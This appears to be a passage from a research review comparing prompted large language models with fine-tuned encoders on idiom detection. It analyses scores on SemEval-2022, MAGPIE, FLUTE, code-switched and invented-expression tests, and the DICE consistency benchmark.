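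| Flan-T5-Large (0.78B) | 0.424 | 0.872 | 0.290 |
| Flan-T5-Base (0.25B) | 0.390 | 0.764 | 0.213 |
| Flan-T5-Small (0.08B) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.203 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 0.654 | 0.791 | 0.872* |
| Best fine-tuned model | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.955* |

All scores are macro-F1 except the two with asterisks, which are F1 for the idiomatic class alone. The SemEval scores are pooled across three languages, and those for the fine-tuned models come from the unseen-expression setting.

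On MAGPIE, GPT-4 had about the same macro-F1 as the best fine-tuned model, without any labelled sentences in its prompt. The 0.06 by which GPT-4 appears to trail is a difference between scores on two different measures.

On FLUTE, a prompted model has the highest score in the table, contrary to the paper's headline. Flan-T5-XL scored 0.956, against 0.952 for the best fine-tuned system. With 250 test pairs, that is a difference of about one answer, so it is fairer to call this a tie. The result is also weak evidence about encoders, because the fine-tuned system was itself a T5 model. Its developers had trained it on general entailment data, then figurative entailment data, then FLUTE. Flan-T5's instruction training also covered more than a thousand tasks, including several entailment tasks like this one.

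SemEval is the only one of the study's three datasets that supports the claim that fine-tuned encoders beat LLMs. The best prompted model there, Gemini, scored 0.672, barely above the organisers' multilingual BERT baseline and more than 0.2 below the winning system. GPT-4 scored below the baseline.

### Larger models do better, up to a point

The Flan-T5 models give the clearest comparison of sizes because they share a design and a training recipe. On MAGPIE their scores rise with every increase in size, from 0.203 to 0.753, while on FLUTE the gains stop at 3 billion parameters. The lowest MAGPIE score is about what a model would get by answering "literal" every time. Flan-T5-Small's 0.333 on FLUTE is exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer every time on a balanced test, so the smallest model was not doing the task at all.

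The Mistral variant, with only 7 billion parameters, beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all three datasets. Phelps and colleagues credit its instruction training for its advantage over the smaller Llama 2, because a model's answer can't be scored unless it is in the requested format.

Among the commercial models, the pattern does not hold on SemEval. Their MAGPIE scores range from 0.559 to 0.896, but their SemEval scores all fall between 0.636 and 0.672, with GPT-4 lowest. Something other than model strength seems to have kept the SemEval scores in that narrow range.

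### What the prompt changes

Phelps and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt with GPT-3.5-turbo on the English SemEval sentences. The default prompt scored 0.739. Opening with "You are an expert in language use" lowered the score to 0.635, and calling the model an expert in idiomatic language lowered it to 0.538. Changing "literal" to "compositional" in the first expert prompt raised its score back to 0.717. The fifth wording dropped the instruction to return only one letter and scored 0.633. Only 3% of its answers were invalid, which can hardly explain a fall of more than 0.10, so the shorter prompt must also have changed many of the valid answers.

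Repeated runs of one prompt differed by up to 0.04, so the gap between the default and the "compositional" prompt could be chance. The 0.20 gap between the best and worst wordings is too large to be chance, and it is larger than the 0.16 gap between the default prompt and the best fine-tuned encoder on English.

Naming the language in the prompt or translating the prompt had mixed effects. For Galician, Gemini's score rose from 0.604 to 0.640 when the English prompt named the language, and to 0.665 when the researchers translated the whole prompt. Flan-T5-XXL's score rose from 0.411 to 0.457 and then 0.477 with the same changes, but GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 0.587 to 0.512 with the translated prompt. For Portuguese, translation raised Flan-T5-XXL's score by 0.11 and slightly lowered the other two. The researchers suspect that the training data contains little Galician and that models may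 mistake it for Portuguese unless the prompt names the language. For English sentences, naming the language lowered the models' scores, by 0.065 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

They also put solved examples into the prompt, using the sentences SemEval supplies for its seen-expression setting. Each example contained the same compound as the test sentence.

| Model | No examples | One example | All available examples |
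|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.693 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.645 | 0.594 | 0.614 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.514 | 0.749 | 0.805 |

With example sentences in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo got worse, and Gemini improved slightly overall but fell in English from 0.766 to 0.685. Flan-T5-XXL improved enormously, to 0.805. The strangest result was Flan-T5-Small's rise from 0.333 to 0.821, the highest SemEval score of any prompted model in the study. The model probably copied labels rather than learning the task from two sentences. Many SemEval compounds come with examples of only one label, and copying that label onto the test sentence often gives the right answer. Phelps and colleagues suspect the same, and their explanation is supported by the model's largest gain being in Galician, where most compounds have examples of only one label. Copying may also explain Flan-T5-XXL's score.

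### Why SemEval looks harder than MAGPIE

Language accounts for about a third of the gap between Gemini and the best encoder on SemEval, which shrinks from 0.22 to 0.14 when the comparison is restricted to English. On the English part, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.739 and Gemini 0.766, both higher than their scores on MAGPIE, which is entirely English. In Portuguese and Galician, they scored between 0.56 and 0.60.

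Language probably doesn't account for GPT-4's result. Phelps and colleagues give no separate English score for GPT-4, but if its score were higher on English by as much as the other two models' scores were, it would be about 0.73, still far below its 0.896 on MAGPIE.

The labelling conventions probably explain much of the rest of the gap, since the prompt did not mention SemEval's rules for names and extended metaphors. In MAGPIE, names belong to the "other" class, which the published test split leaves out. The 2022 team with no labelled training data scored 0.761 on English, level with Gemini, by relying on old word vectors and the rule about capital letters, which also suggests that the conventions matter. They would also explain why the commercial models had similar scores, since a stronger model has no better way of guessing an unstated rule.

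The study didn't test this directly by stating the rules in the prompt. Breaking down the errors by type would also help, and this is possible because the dataset that SemEval grew out of has five finer-grained labels, including "proper noun" and "meta usage".

The remaining explanation is that the models could not tell the two readings apart, which is plausible for the small ones. *Stands to Reason* (2025) tested distilled versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model and found that the smaller ones often failed to state what an expression means, while the larger ones defined expressions accurately. MAGPIE's imbalance also favors a model that has learned only each phrase's usual reading.

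In *Using LLMs to Advance Idiom Corpus Construction*, Arslan, Çakmak and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to label sentences containing 53 English verb–noun idioms, and it scored a macro-F1 of only 0.557. They also had it write 100 idiomatic and 100 literal sentences for each idiom. When they put a few of those sentences into the prompt as examples, its score rose to 0.790. Although the experiment had a different purpose, it suggests that GPT-4's low score without examples was at least partly a failure to apply what it knew, since it had written the examples itself.

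### Advantages on both sides

A fine-tuned encoder learns patterns specific to its dataset along with the task, and some of those patterns have nothing to do with idioms. Phelps and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Boisson and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned to identify metaphors in artificially constructed datasets did nearly as well with the target phrase or its context hidden as with the full sentence. An LLM prompted without labelled examples cannot learn such cues from the dataset, so its score may better reflect how it will perform on new text. The encoder's advantage is still legitimate for someone who wants SemEval's labels on similar data.

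The LLMs may also have had an advantage, because the test text could have been in their training data. Having seen the sentences would help a little, but having seen their labels would help much more, and the labels of MAGPIE and FLUTE are public while SemEval's test labels are not. GPT-4 did well on MAGPIE and FLUTE and badly on SemEval, which is the pattern contamination would produce. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5-turbo, from the same company, scored only 0.559 on MAGPIE, and the datasets also differ in language and conventions. Phelps and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out contamination.

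### Comparisons since 2024

Arslan and colleagues also give a side-by-side comparison in four languages. They fine-tuned several encoders on human-written sentences and others on sentences written by GPT-4, then tested all the models on human data. The table shows macro-F1, with the best encoder in each column.

| Language | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, human examples | Encoder, GPT-4's sentences | Encoder, human data |
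|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.557 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.890 |
| Japanese | 0.754 | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.944 |
| Italian | 0.718 | 0.877 | 0.766 | 0.892 |
| Turkish | 0.664 | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.888 |

Encoders trained on human data outscored GPT-4 in every language, but by only about 0.02 in Italian and Turkish. The gap was widest in Japanese, where the encoders had roughly 650 training sentences per idiom and GPT-4 had a handful. Since the encoders had trained on the same idioms that appeared in the test, these scores should be compared with SemEval's seen-expression results. They don't show how well either kind of model performs on a new phrase.

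GPT-4's score depended heavily on the choice of examples. In English, one idiomatic and one literal example of a different, randomly chosen idiom lowered its score from 0.557 to 0.512, while one of each for the idiom being tested raised it to 0.656. Three of each raised it to 0.750, or to 0.790 when the literal examples came first. Five of each did slightly worse than three. GPT-4 seems to have learned about the particular idiom from these sentences, since examples of a different idiom didn't help.

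Newer prompted models have narrowed the gap with fine-tuned ones but have not clearly closed it. *Exploring Turkish Idiomaticity with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 of 90% for mDeBERTa-V3, a fine-tuned encoder, and 84% for OpenAI's o3 with examples in the prompt. The other LLMs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored lower than o3.

Karakaş (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, found that prompted LLMs given a rich set of examples could match or beat a fine-tuned Turkish BERT on idiomatic sentences. The test covered Turkish light verb constructions, in which a verb with little meaning of its own combines with a noun, as in the English "take a walk". Without examples, the three LLMs handled the literal sentences well but missed most of the idiomatic ones, showing a bias toward literal readings.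 One example improved this but could introduce a strong bias of its own. The test had only 147 sentences, so a few different answers would change the ranking.

The strongest prompted model in these side-by-side comparisons is o3, released in April 2025. It is an open question whether a current frontier model, given SemEval's rules in its prompt, would still trail an encoder from 2022. Testing this would be cheap, since running GPT-4 on the SemEval test set cost Phelps and colleagues 11 dollars.

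### Fine-tuning the LLM itself

Fine-tuning a small LLM is an alternative to both prompting an LLM and fine-tuning an encoder. Ciminari and Barrón-Cedeño fine-tuned one, Llama 3.2 1B, on about 18,000 examples in English, Italian and Portuguese. They used QLoRA, which leaves the model's original weights (more than a billion) unchanged and trains a small set of added ones (about 850,000). None of the test idioms appeared in training.

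Fine-tuning with English instructions raised F1 from 0.713 to 0.956 on English sentences, from 0.628 to 0.902 on Italian and from 0.610 to 0.890 on Portuguese. The paper's text describes gains of "more than 2 points", but its scores show gains of more than 20. After fine-tuning, English instructions worked best even for Italian and Portuguese.

These gains overstate what the model learned about idioms. The scoring counts any answer as "idiomatic" unless it contains a word such as "none" or "not". If the reported F1 is for the idiomatic class, as the description suggests, a model that always outputs a phrase would score 0.667 on balanced data. The untuned model did little better than that in English and worse in the other languages, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer "none". Some of the negative sentences also look easy, such as one about universities demonstrating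 quadcopters that contains no obvious idiom. The 0.956 is therefore not comparable with the 0.902 of the best encoder on English SemEval, and the paper includes no encoder trained on the same data.

Fine-tuning did not always help. In an earlier thesis, Ciminari fine-tuned the same base model for the same task, and it became slightly worse at separating idiomatic from literal sentences. She suggested limitations of the dataset and untuned training settings as possible causes. Hasan fine-tuned GPT-4o on the SemEval data, and it reached only 0.743.

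A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same sentences. In *Not Just a Piece of Cake*, Hefetz, Golan Hashiloni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both kinds to find unmarked idioms. To save money, they trained the Llama models on 1,500 sentences per language, but they trained the encoders on the full training sets, which had almost 38,000 sentences in English.

### IdiomX and the scores that get repeated

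*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, contains more than 190,000 examples of over 12,000 idioms, split almost evenly between idiomatic and literal uses. It can't show whether prompted large models outperform fine-tuned small ones, because its detection task compares three classifiers and includes no prompted LLM. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.926, and the smaller DistilBERT reached 0.919.

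The third classifier makes those scores less impressive. It considers only which words occur in a sentence and how distinctive they are, ignoring their order, yet it scored 0.865. Word choice alone is therefore enough to predict most of the labels. The words could be legitimate evidence from context, but models of GPT-4's class wrote many of the sentences, and Sharara and Abi Akl acknowledge that this may have left regularities of style. The same models supplied labels, which the pipeline checked automatically, and some look wrong. For example, the dataset labels a sentence beginning "At first blush, the committee's reputation" as literal. RoBERTa's answer of "idiomatic" counts as one of its most confident errors, but it was surely right, since a reputation cannot literally blush. An LLM tested on IdiomX would be scored against labels from an older LLM.

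*Span Modeling for Idiomaticity and Figurative Language Detection with Span Contrastive Loss* (Matheny, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports that fine-tuned BERT-type and older recurrent models have achieved the best results, but the record scores it lists also need careful reading. The 93.85% it gives for SemEval is the 2022 result for compounds seen in training. For the idioms in FLUTE, it lists the original baseline of 79.2%, although a fine-tuned system had reached 0.952 in 2022 and a prompted Flan-T5-XL 0.956 in 2024.

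## Testing in Portuguese, Galician and code-switched text

The LLMs that Phelps and colleagues tested did worse in Portuguese and Galician than in English, possibly because they relied on memorized text. A model trained on thousands of English sentences containing "swan song" may label a new one correctly because it resembles the old ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multiword Expressions in Multilingual and Code-Switched Contexts*, Laureano De Leon, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2025) tried to reduce this advantage by putting expressions into contexts that are rare in training data. They concluded that GPT-4 and three other LLMs could not outperform a small fine-tuned encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base, and that the LLMs relied heavily on patterns from pretraining. Their scores only partly support the first conclusion and barely support the second.

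### Mixing in Spanish

The study uses the sentences from SemEval-2022 Task 2. Portuguese and Galician are rarer than English in training data. To get even rarer contexts, the researchers added code-switching, which means alternating between languages within one conversation or text. Bilingual people often do this, and some mixtures have names, such as Spanglish. One test item begins "Takes about tres años for the last milk tooth to come in" and ends "después de que el first one sprouts". The Spanish replaces "three years" and "after the" in the English original.

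GPT-4-turbo generated the code-switched sentences, each mixing Spanish with English, Portuguese or Galician. It was prompted to switch some of the words into Spanish, balance the two languages, and leave the multiword expression unchanged.

Code-switching changes only the words around the expression, so a model can still recognise "milk tooth" and recall what it means. The mixed sentences may also have been somewhat familiar to GPT-4, since the version tested, gpt-4-0125-preview, appears to have generated them.

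The researchers do not report that bilingual speakers checked the sentences. In the conference version of the paper, Laureano De Leon, Abbas and colleagues (2025) concede that synthetic text may not be fully natural, but they consider it coherent and note that real code-switched data is scarce and expensive to collect.

### Old models, short answers

The other three models were GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The GPT versions date from January 2024 and Llama 3 from April 2024, so they were about a year old when the study came out in April 2025.

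Each model answered under three prompts, and the scores below are averaged across them. One prompt gave the model the role of a linguist, one told it to work out the meaning of the text before answering, and ChatGPT wrote the third. The researchers capped answers at five tokens for the GPT models and seven for Llama, so the models had no room to write out any reasoning under the second prompt. They ran the detection and sentence-meaning tasks both with and without a few worked examples. When they included examples for detection, they used three in English and two in Portuguese.

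### Detection, and a baseline under the wrong name

In the detection task, the models had to answer "idiom" or "literal" for each of the 2,342 sentences in the SemEval test set. The study labels its baseline XLM-RoBERTa-base, but the scores match those of the organisers' multilingual BERT to four decimal places in all three languages, so the baseline is almost certainly multilingual BERT. Joung and Kim (2022), in *HYU at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, trained a plain XLM-RoBERTa-base on the same data and reported the best of five runs. The table gives macro-F1 for both encoders and for the LLMs prompted without examples.

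| Model | English | Portuguese | Galician | All | All, code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.748 | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.634 | 0.640 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.524 | 0.608 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.692 | 0.510 | 0.442 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.701 | 0.463 | 0.364 | 0.527 | 0.562 |
| Study's baseline (multilingual BERT) | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.507 | 0.654 | – |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base (Joung and Kim) | 0.723 | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.632 | – |

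GPT-4 beat the study's baseline in English and Galician but scored 0.11 lower in Portuguese, which left it 0.02 behind overall. It also beat the real XLM-RoBERTa-base in English and Galician and lost to it in Portuguese, and their overall scores were level. GPT-3.5-turbo beat the study's baseline in English and Galician too, while the Llama models scored below that baseline in all three languages.

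Adding examples to the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4. It raised Llama 3 70B to 0.750 in English, level with GPT-4. Llama 3 8B fell to 0.236 overall because most of its answers no longer followed the one-word label format, so its score is little evidence of how well it distinguishes idiomatic from literal uses.

The baselines are easy to beat, though. The best SemEval system for unseen compounds scored 0.890, and even Joung and Kim's modest system, built on XLM-RoBERTa-base, reached 0.723.

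The encoders also had advantages unrelated to rare contexts. They had learned SemEval's labelling rules in training, while none of the three prompts includes them. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also gave their baseline the sentences before and after the one to be labelled, while the sample inputs for the LLMs consist of a single sentence. The encoders had no Galician training data for this setting, and GPT-4 scored higher than they did in Galician.

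The pattern of errors suggests that unstated labelling rules lowered the LLMs' scores. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B come from different companies but tended to fail on the same expressions, with a correlation of 0.70 between their error rates. The correlation between the two GPT models was only 0.32. Laureano De Leon and colleagues suspect that shared limits in architecture or training data are responsible, but two fairly capable models would also make the same errors if both used the ordinary sense of "idiom" while the labels followed a different one. The expressions that every model always got right include the Galician for "white shirt", "educational centres" and "red blood cells", which hardly need any context.

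All four models had slightly higher detection scores on code-switched sentences, the rarest context in the study. If the models had been relying on remembered contexts, their scores should have fallen. The researchers attribute the improvement to Spanish, which is probably more common in the training data than Portuguese or Galician. That can't explain why the English scores also rose a little, but those rises are small enough to be noise.

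### Judging whether two sentences mean the same

The scores did fall in the second task, which turns SemEval's similarity subtask into a true-or-false question. The model reads two sentences, such as "Witten's swan song was far from a hit" and the same sentence with "final performance" in place of "swan song", and answers "true" if their meanings are similar. The roughly 975 pairs are in English and Portuguese and come from the development data. The labels for that data are public, so this task lacks the protection against contamination that the researchers claim for SemEval's hidden test labels.

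| Model | English | Portuguese | All | English–Spanish | Portuguese–Spanish | All, code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.718 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.620 | 0.554 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.763 | 0.630 | 0.700 | 0.546 | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.640 | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.537 | 0.569 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.680 | 0.507 | 0.597 | 0.501 | 0.419 | 0.462 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.487 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.440 | 0.499 |
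| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.675 | 0.718 | 0.702 |

Without examples, every LLM scores lower than the encoder in both English and Portuguese. With examples, GPT-4 matches the encoder in English but still scores 0.14 lower in Portuguese.

Part of that lead may come from a learned threshold for how alike two sentences must be to count as similar. Two sentences that differ in a single noun phrase share most of their content, so a model could reasonably call them "similar" even if that difference changes the meaning. The prompts set no threshold, but an encoder fine-tuned on pairs like these would have learned one. The researchers do not describe how they trained the encoder for this task.

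On code-switched pairs, GPT-4 lost 0.08 without examples and the encoder lost 0.07, so whatever made these pairs harder affected both kinds of model about equally. One likely cause is that GPT-4-turbo rewrote the two sentences of each pair, originally identical except for the phrase, under different prompts. The prompt for sentences containing an expression required the expression, such as "swan song", to stay in English, while the prompt for paraphrased sentences told the model to code-switch everything. The words of a paraphrase could therefore turn into Spanish, and the rest of the two sentences could end up mixed in different ways.

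The researchers describe GPT-4 as the only LLM able to handle English–Spanish text in this task. The scores without examples support this, but with examples GPT-4 fell to 0.546 on these pairs, below Llama 3 8B at 0.617.

### What code-switching does without idioms

Code-switched text lowers scores even on tasks that don't involve idioms. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models factual questions in English and in mixtures of English with twelve other languages (*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*). Scores were about 11% lower on average for the mixed text, and GPT-4.1's fell from 40.1 to 36.8. A similar drop in the meaning task is therefore weak evidence that models struggle with idioms in particular.

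The effect of mixing also depends on which language is inserted into which. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced English nouns with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones in standard comprehension and knowledge tests, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.70 to 0.66 or 0.67. When they put English words into texts in the other languages, scores often rose. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B in Arabic, from 0.35 to 0.48. Adding words from a language the model knows better seems to help, which is consistent with the researchers' explanation for the Galician and Portuguese gains in detection.

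Unnatural sentences could also be a cause, but how likely this is depends on the language pair. Winata and colleagues asked native speakers to rate the naturalness of mixed questions written by GPT-5.2. Spanish–English questions scored between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5, depending on how the model had been told to mix the languages, while French–English questions scored between 1.1 and 3.2. Nobody has published such ratings for the mixtures of Spanish with Portuguese or Galician written by GPT-4-turbo, an older model.

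### Invented expressions

In the study's new task, the researchers replaced each familiar expression with a made-up one and gave the model the original's definition. For instance, "high life" became "wrawpths chaumb", so one test sentence describes Eve Jobs as still living the wrawpths chaumb. The researchers adapted the idea from WinoDict, a 2023 test of whether models can learn invented words from definitions. The table compares scores for real and invented expressions when the model was given no examples.

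| Model | Detection, English: real | Invented | Detection, Portuguese: real | Invented | Meaning, both languages: real | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.748 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.668 | 0.518 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.714 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.692 | 0.551 | 0.510 | 0.560 | 0.597 | 0.429 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.701 | 0.570 | 0.463 | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.511 |
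| Random baseline | – | 0.544 | – | 0.517 | – | 0.503 |

Laureano De Leon and colleagues report that detection is notably worse with invented expressions and take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of the real ones. Detection was worse in English, but in Portuguese all four models did better with the invented expressions. Perhaps the definitions helped them with compounds they didn't know. This comparison isn't enough to tell, because the real expressions were scored on the test set and the invented ones on the development set, which has different sentences and compounds.

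The detection question also stops making sense when the phrase is invented. The words in "wrawpths chaumb" mean nothing, so the phrase has no literal reading. Its only meaning is the one given in the prompt, and either "literal" or "idiom" could be a defensible label for a use with that meaning. The GPT models still scored above chance, which suggests that they used some information from the context or the definition.

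The meaning task is a fairer comparison because it uses the same pairs in both conditions, and scores on it dropped to about the level of guessing. This is the study's best evidence that the models could not apply a definition they had just read. The result is surprising because the definition of "swan song" must be close to "final performance". It would be more convincing if the researchers had shown that people could do the task with the same instructions.

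### Memory for idioms and memory for sentences

Even if invented phrases alone caused a model's performance to drop, that would not show that the model lacks understanding, because people also have to remember what "swan song" means. Relying on memory is a fault only when a model has memorised sentences and their labels, or gives a phrase its usual reading regardless of the context. Replacing the phrase prevents the model from using these kinds of memory, but also from using what it has learned about the phrase's meaning.

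Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tested memory more directly. They gave models an idiom without its last word, such as "every cloud has a silver", and counted it as memorised if the model could supply the missing word. They then asked for the meaning of the whole idiom in a five-option question. To be marked correct, a model had to choose the right answer three times, with the options in a different order each time. GPT-4o was correct for 96.4% of the memorised English idioms and 90.4% of the others. In Korean the figures were 83.3% and 72.9%.

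Memorisation therefore helps, but GPT-4o did well without it, at least as this test measures memorisation. Memorised wording may not explain the whole gap, because the idioms a model can complete are probably also more common, giving it more chances to learn their meanings. When Kim and colleagues added an example sentence, accuracy rose for every model they tested, with the largest gains in Korean and Turkish.

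Their results also count against the claim that information in the prompt does not help. They had GPT-4o rate how well sentences written by other models conveyed an idiom's meaning, and compared its ratings with people's. The rank correlation was 0.13 without the idiom's meaning in the prompt and 0.78 with it. Similarly, *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for proprietary models given both an idiom's meaning and a sentence using it. These were real idioms, so the failure with "wrawpths chaumb" may be specific to nonsense words, to the older models or to the way the question was asked.

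Neither result shows whether a model that knows an idiom also notices when a sentence uses the same words literally.

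## DICE: the same wording in idiomatic and literal sentences

To test whether a model notices a literal use, researchers need sentences in which only the context shows that the use is literal. In older datasets, the form of the phrase often shows this too. "He kicked the tin bucket angrily" and "the bucket was kicked by him" can hardly report a death, because the idiom does not allow an extra adjective or the passive. A model can use such features as a shortcut to predict the label without understanding the phrase in its context. According to Mi and colleagues, most literal uses in MAGPIE differ from the idiom in some such way. They give no count, but the claim is plausible because Haagsma and colleagues designed the MAGPIE search to include inserted words and passives.

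In July 2025, Mi and colleagues published DICE (Dataset for Idiomatic Contrastive Evaluation), in which each phrase has the same wording in its idiomatic and literal sentences. They concluded that LLMs often fail to use context, which fits the scores of the weaker models they tested but not those of the best ones.

### How far half the input goes

Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, measured how well a model performs with part of the sentence missing. They fine-tuned three versions of BERT on more than twenty English datasets of metaphors and idioms. One version was given the whole sentence with the phrase marked, one only the phrase, and one the sentence with the phrase masked. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the idiom datasets, first for phrases that also occur in the training data and then for phrases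 that don't.

| Dataset | Seen: full sentence | Seen: phrase only | Seen: context only | New: full sentence | New: phrase only | New: context only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGPIE | 0.948 | 0.911 | 0.812 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.784 |
| English compounds from *AStitchInLanguageModels* | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.759 | 0.774 | 0.701 | 0.688 |
| SemEval 2013 | 0.912 | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.770 | 0.466 | 0.767 |

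On MAGPIE phrases it had seen in training, BERT scored 0.911 without any context. Most of these phrases have one dominant reading, so a model can learn which one it is. More surprisingly, BERT still scored 0.799 on phrases it had not seen in training. One explanation is that an altered form, such as "tin bucket", suggests a literal use whatever the phrase. BERT may also have learned in pretraining which phrases are usually idioms, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations. On SemEval 2013, the phrase alone did not help at all with new expressions.

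Boisson and colleagues also treat a model's success when the phrase is hidden as a sign of bias, but this is less damaging because the task requires working out the reading from the surrounding words. Some of that success could still come from the type of text, which is itself a clue to the reading in MAGPIE.

### Building DICE

Mi and colleagues started with 783 idioms. Of these, 680 were phrasal idioms listed in both MAGPIE and SLIDE, a lexicon that records the sentiment of idioms. The other 103 were noun compounds from two existing datasets. The team left out compounds such as "skin tone", whose literal meaning is hard to override.

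GPT-4 then wrote three sentences for each idiom, with instructions to use it literally and leave its wording unchanged. Four annotators with at least three years of university-level experience in linguistics reviewed the 2,349 sentences and accepted 1,033 (44%). In 465 of the rejected sentences, GPT-4 had still used the idiom idiomatically, as in one about a hiker's "close call" at the edge of a cliff. Another 462 contained expressions that the annotators thought could not be used literally, such as "day in, day out". Most of the rest were ambiguous or made no sense. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

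For each accepted literal sentence, the researchers added an idiomatic sentence from MAGPIE or *AStitchInLanguageModels* that contains the same phrase. "Against the grain", for example, is literal in advice to carpenters about sanding wood and idiomatic in a sentence about a woman who gives in out of duty. The dataset has 2,066 sentences for 402 phrases. Each phrase appears in two, four or six sentences (5.1 on average), half of them idiomatic.

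This design rules out both shortcuts that could explain BERT's score on bare MAGPIE phrases. A model can't tell the two uses apart by their wording, and one that always gives a phrase its usual reading will be right exactly half the time. The design also narrows the range of idioms. By the paper's count, all 103 compounds passed the check, but only 299 of the 680 phrasal idioms did, so DICE covers idioms for which someone can imagine a plausible literal scene.

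### Lenient and strict consistency

Besides accuracy, Mi and colleagues report two scores that treat the phrase, rather than the sentence, as the unit. Let $E$ be the set of phrases. For a phrase $e$, let $C_e^{fig}$ be 1 if the model labels all its idiomatic sentences correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $C_e^{lit}$ be the same for its literal sentences. Then:

$$\text{lenient consistency} = \frac{1}{2|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \left( C_e^{fig} + C_e^{lit} \right)$$

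$$\text{strict consistency} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} C_e^{fig} \cdot C_e^{lit}$$

Suppose that "blow off steam" appears in three idiomatic and three literal sentences. A model labels all of them correctly except a literal one about an old locomotive, which it calls idiomatic. Its accuracy on the phrase is 5/6, or 83%. Since $C^{fig}$ is 1 and $C^{lit}$ is 0, the phrase gets half credit for lenient consistency and none for strict consistency.

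A model that ignores context and gives each phrase a fixed label would score 50% on accuracy and lenient consistency but 0% on strict consistency. Strict consistency is harder to achieve for phrases with more sentences, because a phrase with one error in six sentences fails just as it would with six errors.

### What thirteen models scored

Mi and colleagues tested thirteen models, the strongest being Llama 3.1 405B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked each model whether the named expression was figurative or literal in the sentence, told it to answer "i" or "l", and averaged the results over three wordings of the question. The table shows zero-shot results in percent. The columns for idiomatic and literal sentences are estimates calculated from the published figures.

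| Model | Overall accuracy | Idiomatic sentences correct | Literal sentences correct | Lenient consistency | Strict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5 | 90 | 87 | 79.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 93 | 81 | 77.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | – | – | 70.3 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 88 | 66 | 63.3 | 33.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 76.4 | 80 | 73 | 61.4 | 32.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.5 | 92 | 59 | 63.5 | 32.8 |
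| Llama 2 70B | 69.6 | 98 | 42 | 59.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.3 | 93 | 24 | 46.9 | 5.6 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 50.1 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The estimates are necessary because the paper's "accuracy" columns for the two readings behave like F1 scores. Flan-T5-Small has a literal consistency of 100%, so it must have labelled every literal sentence correctly, but its literal "accuracy" is 66.7%. A model that always answers "literal" on balanced data would have an F1 of 66.7%, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

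If the columns are F1 scores, the true shares can be recovered. Let $A$ be the overall accuracy and $F$ the F1 for the idiomatic class, both as fractions. Because half the sentences are idiomatic, the share of idiomatic sentences labelled correctly is

$$a = \frac{F\,(1 - A)}{1 - F}$$

and the share of literal ones is $2A - a$. The results are approximate, since the published figures are averages over three prompts, but they reproduce the paper's other column to within about a point. GPT-4o is the exception. Its two F1 scores average 87.2, which is impossible with an accuracy of 84.3 if every answer is one of the two labels. It may have given some answers that were neither.

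F1 hides much of a model's bias toward idiomatic readings. Llama 2 70B had F1 scores of 76.3 for idiomatic uses and 56.6 for literal ones, but it got about 98% of the idiomatic sentences right and 42% of the literal ones, so it called most literal uses idiomatic. GPT-3.5-turbo had a milder form of the same bias, and Llama 3.1 405B had almost none. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* tests newer models for this bias.

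GPT-4 also scored 88.5% overall. Mi and colleagues set this result aside because GPT-4 had written DICE's literal sentences, though it scored no higher on them than Llama 3.1.

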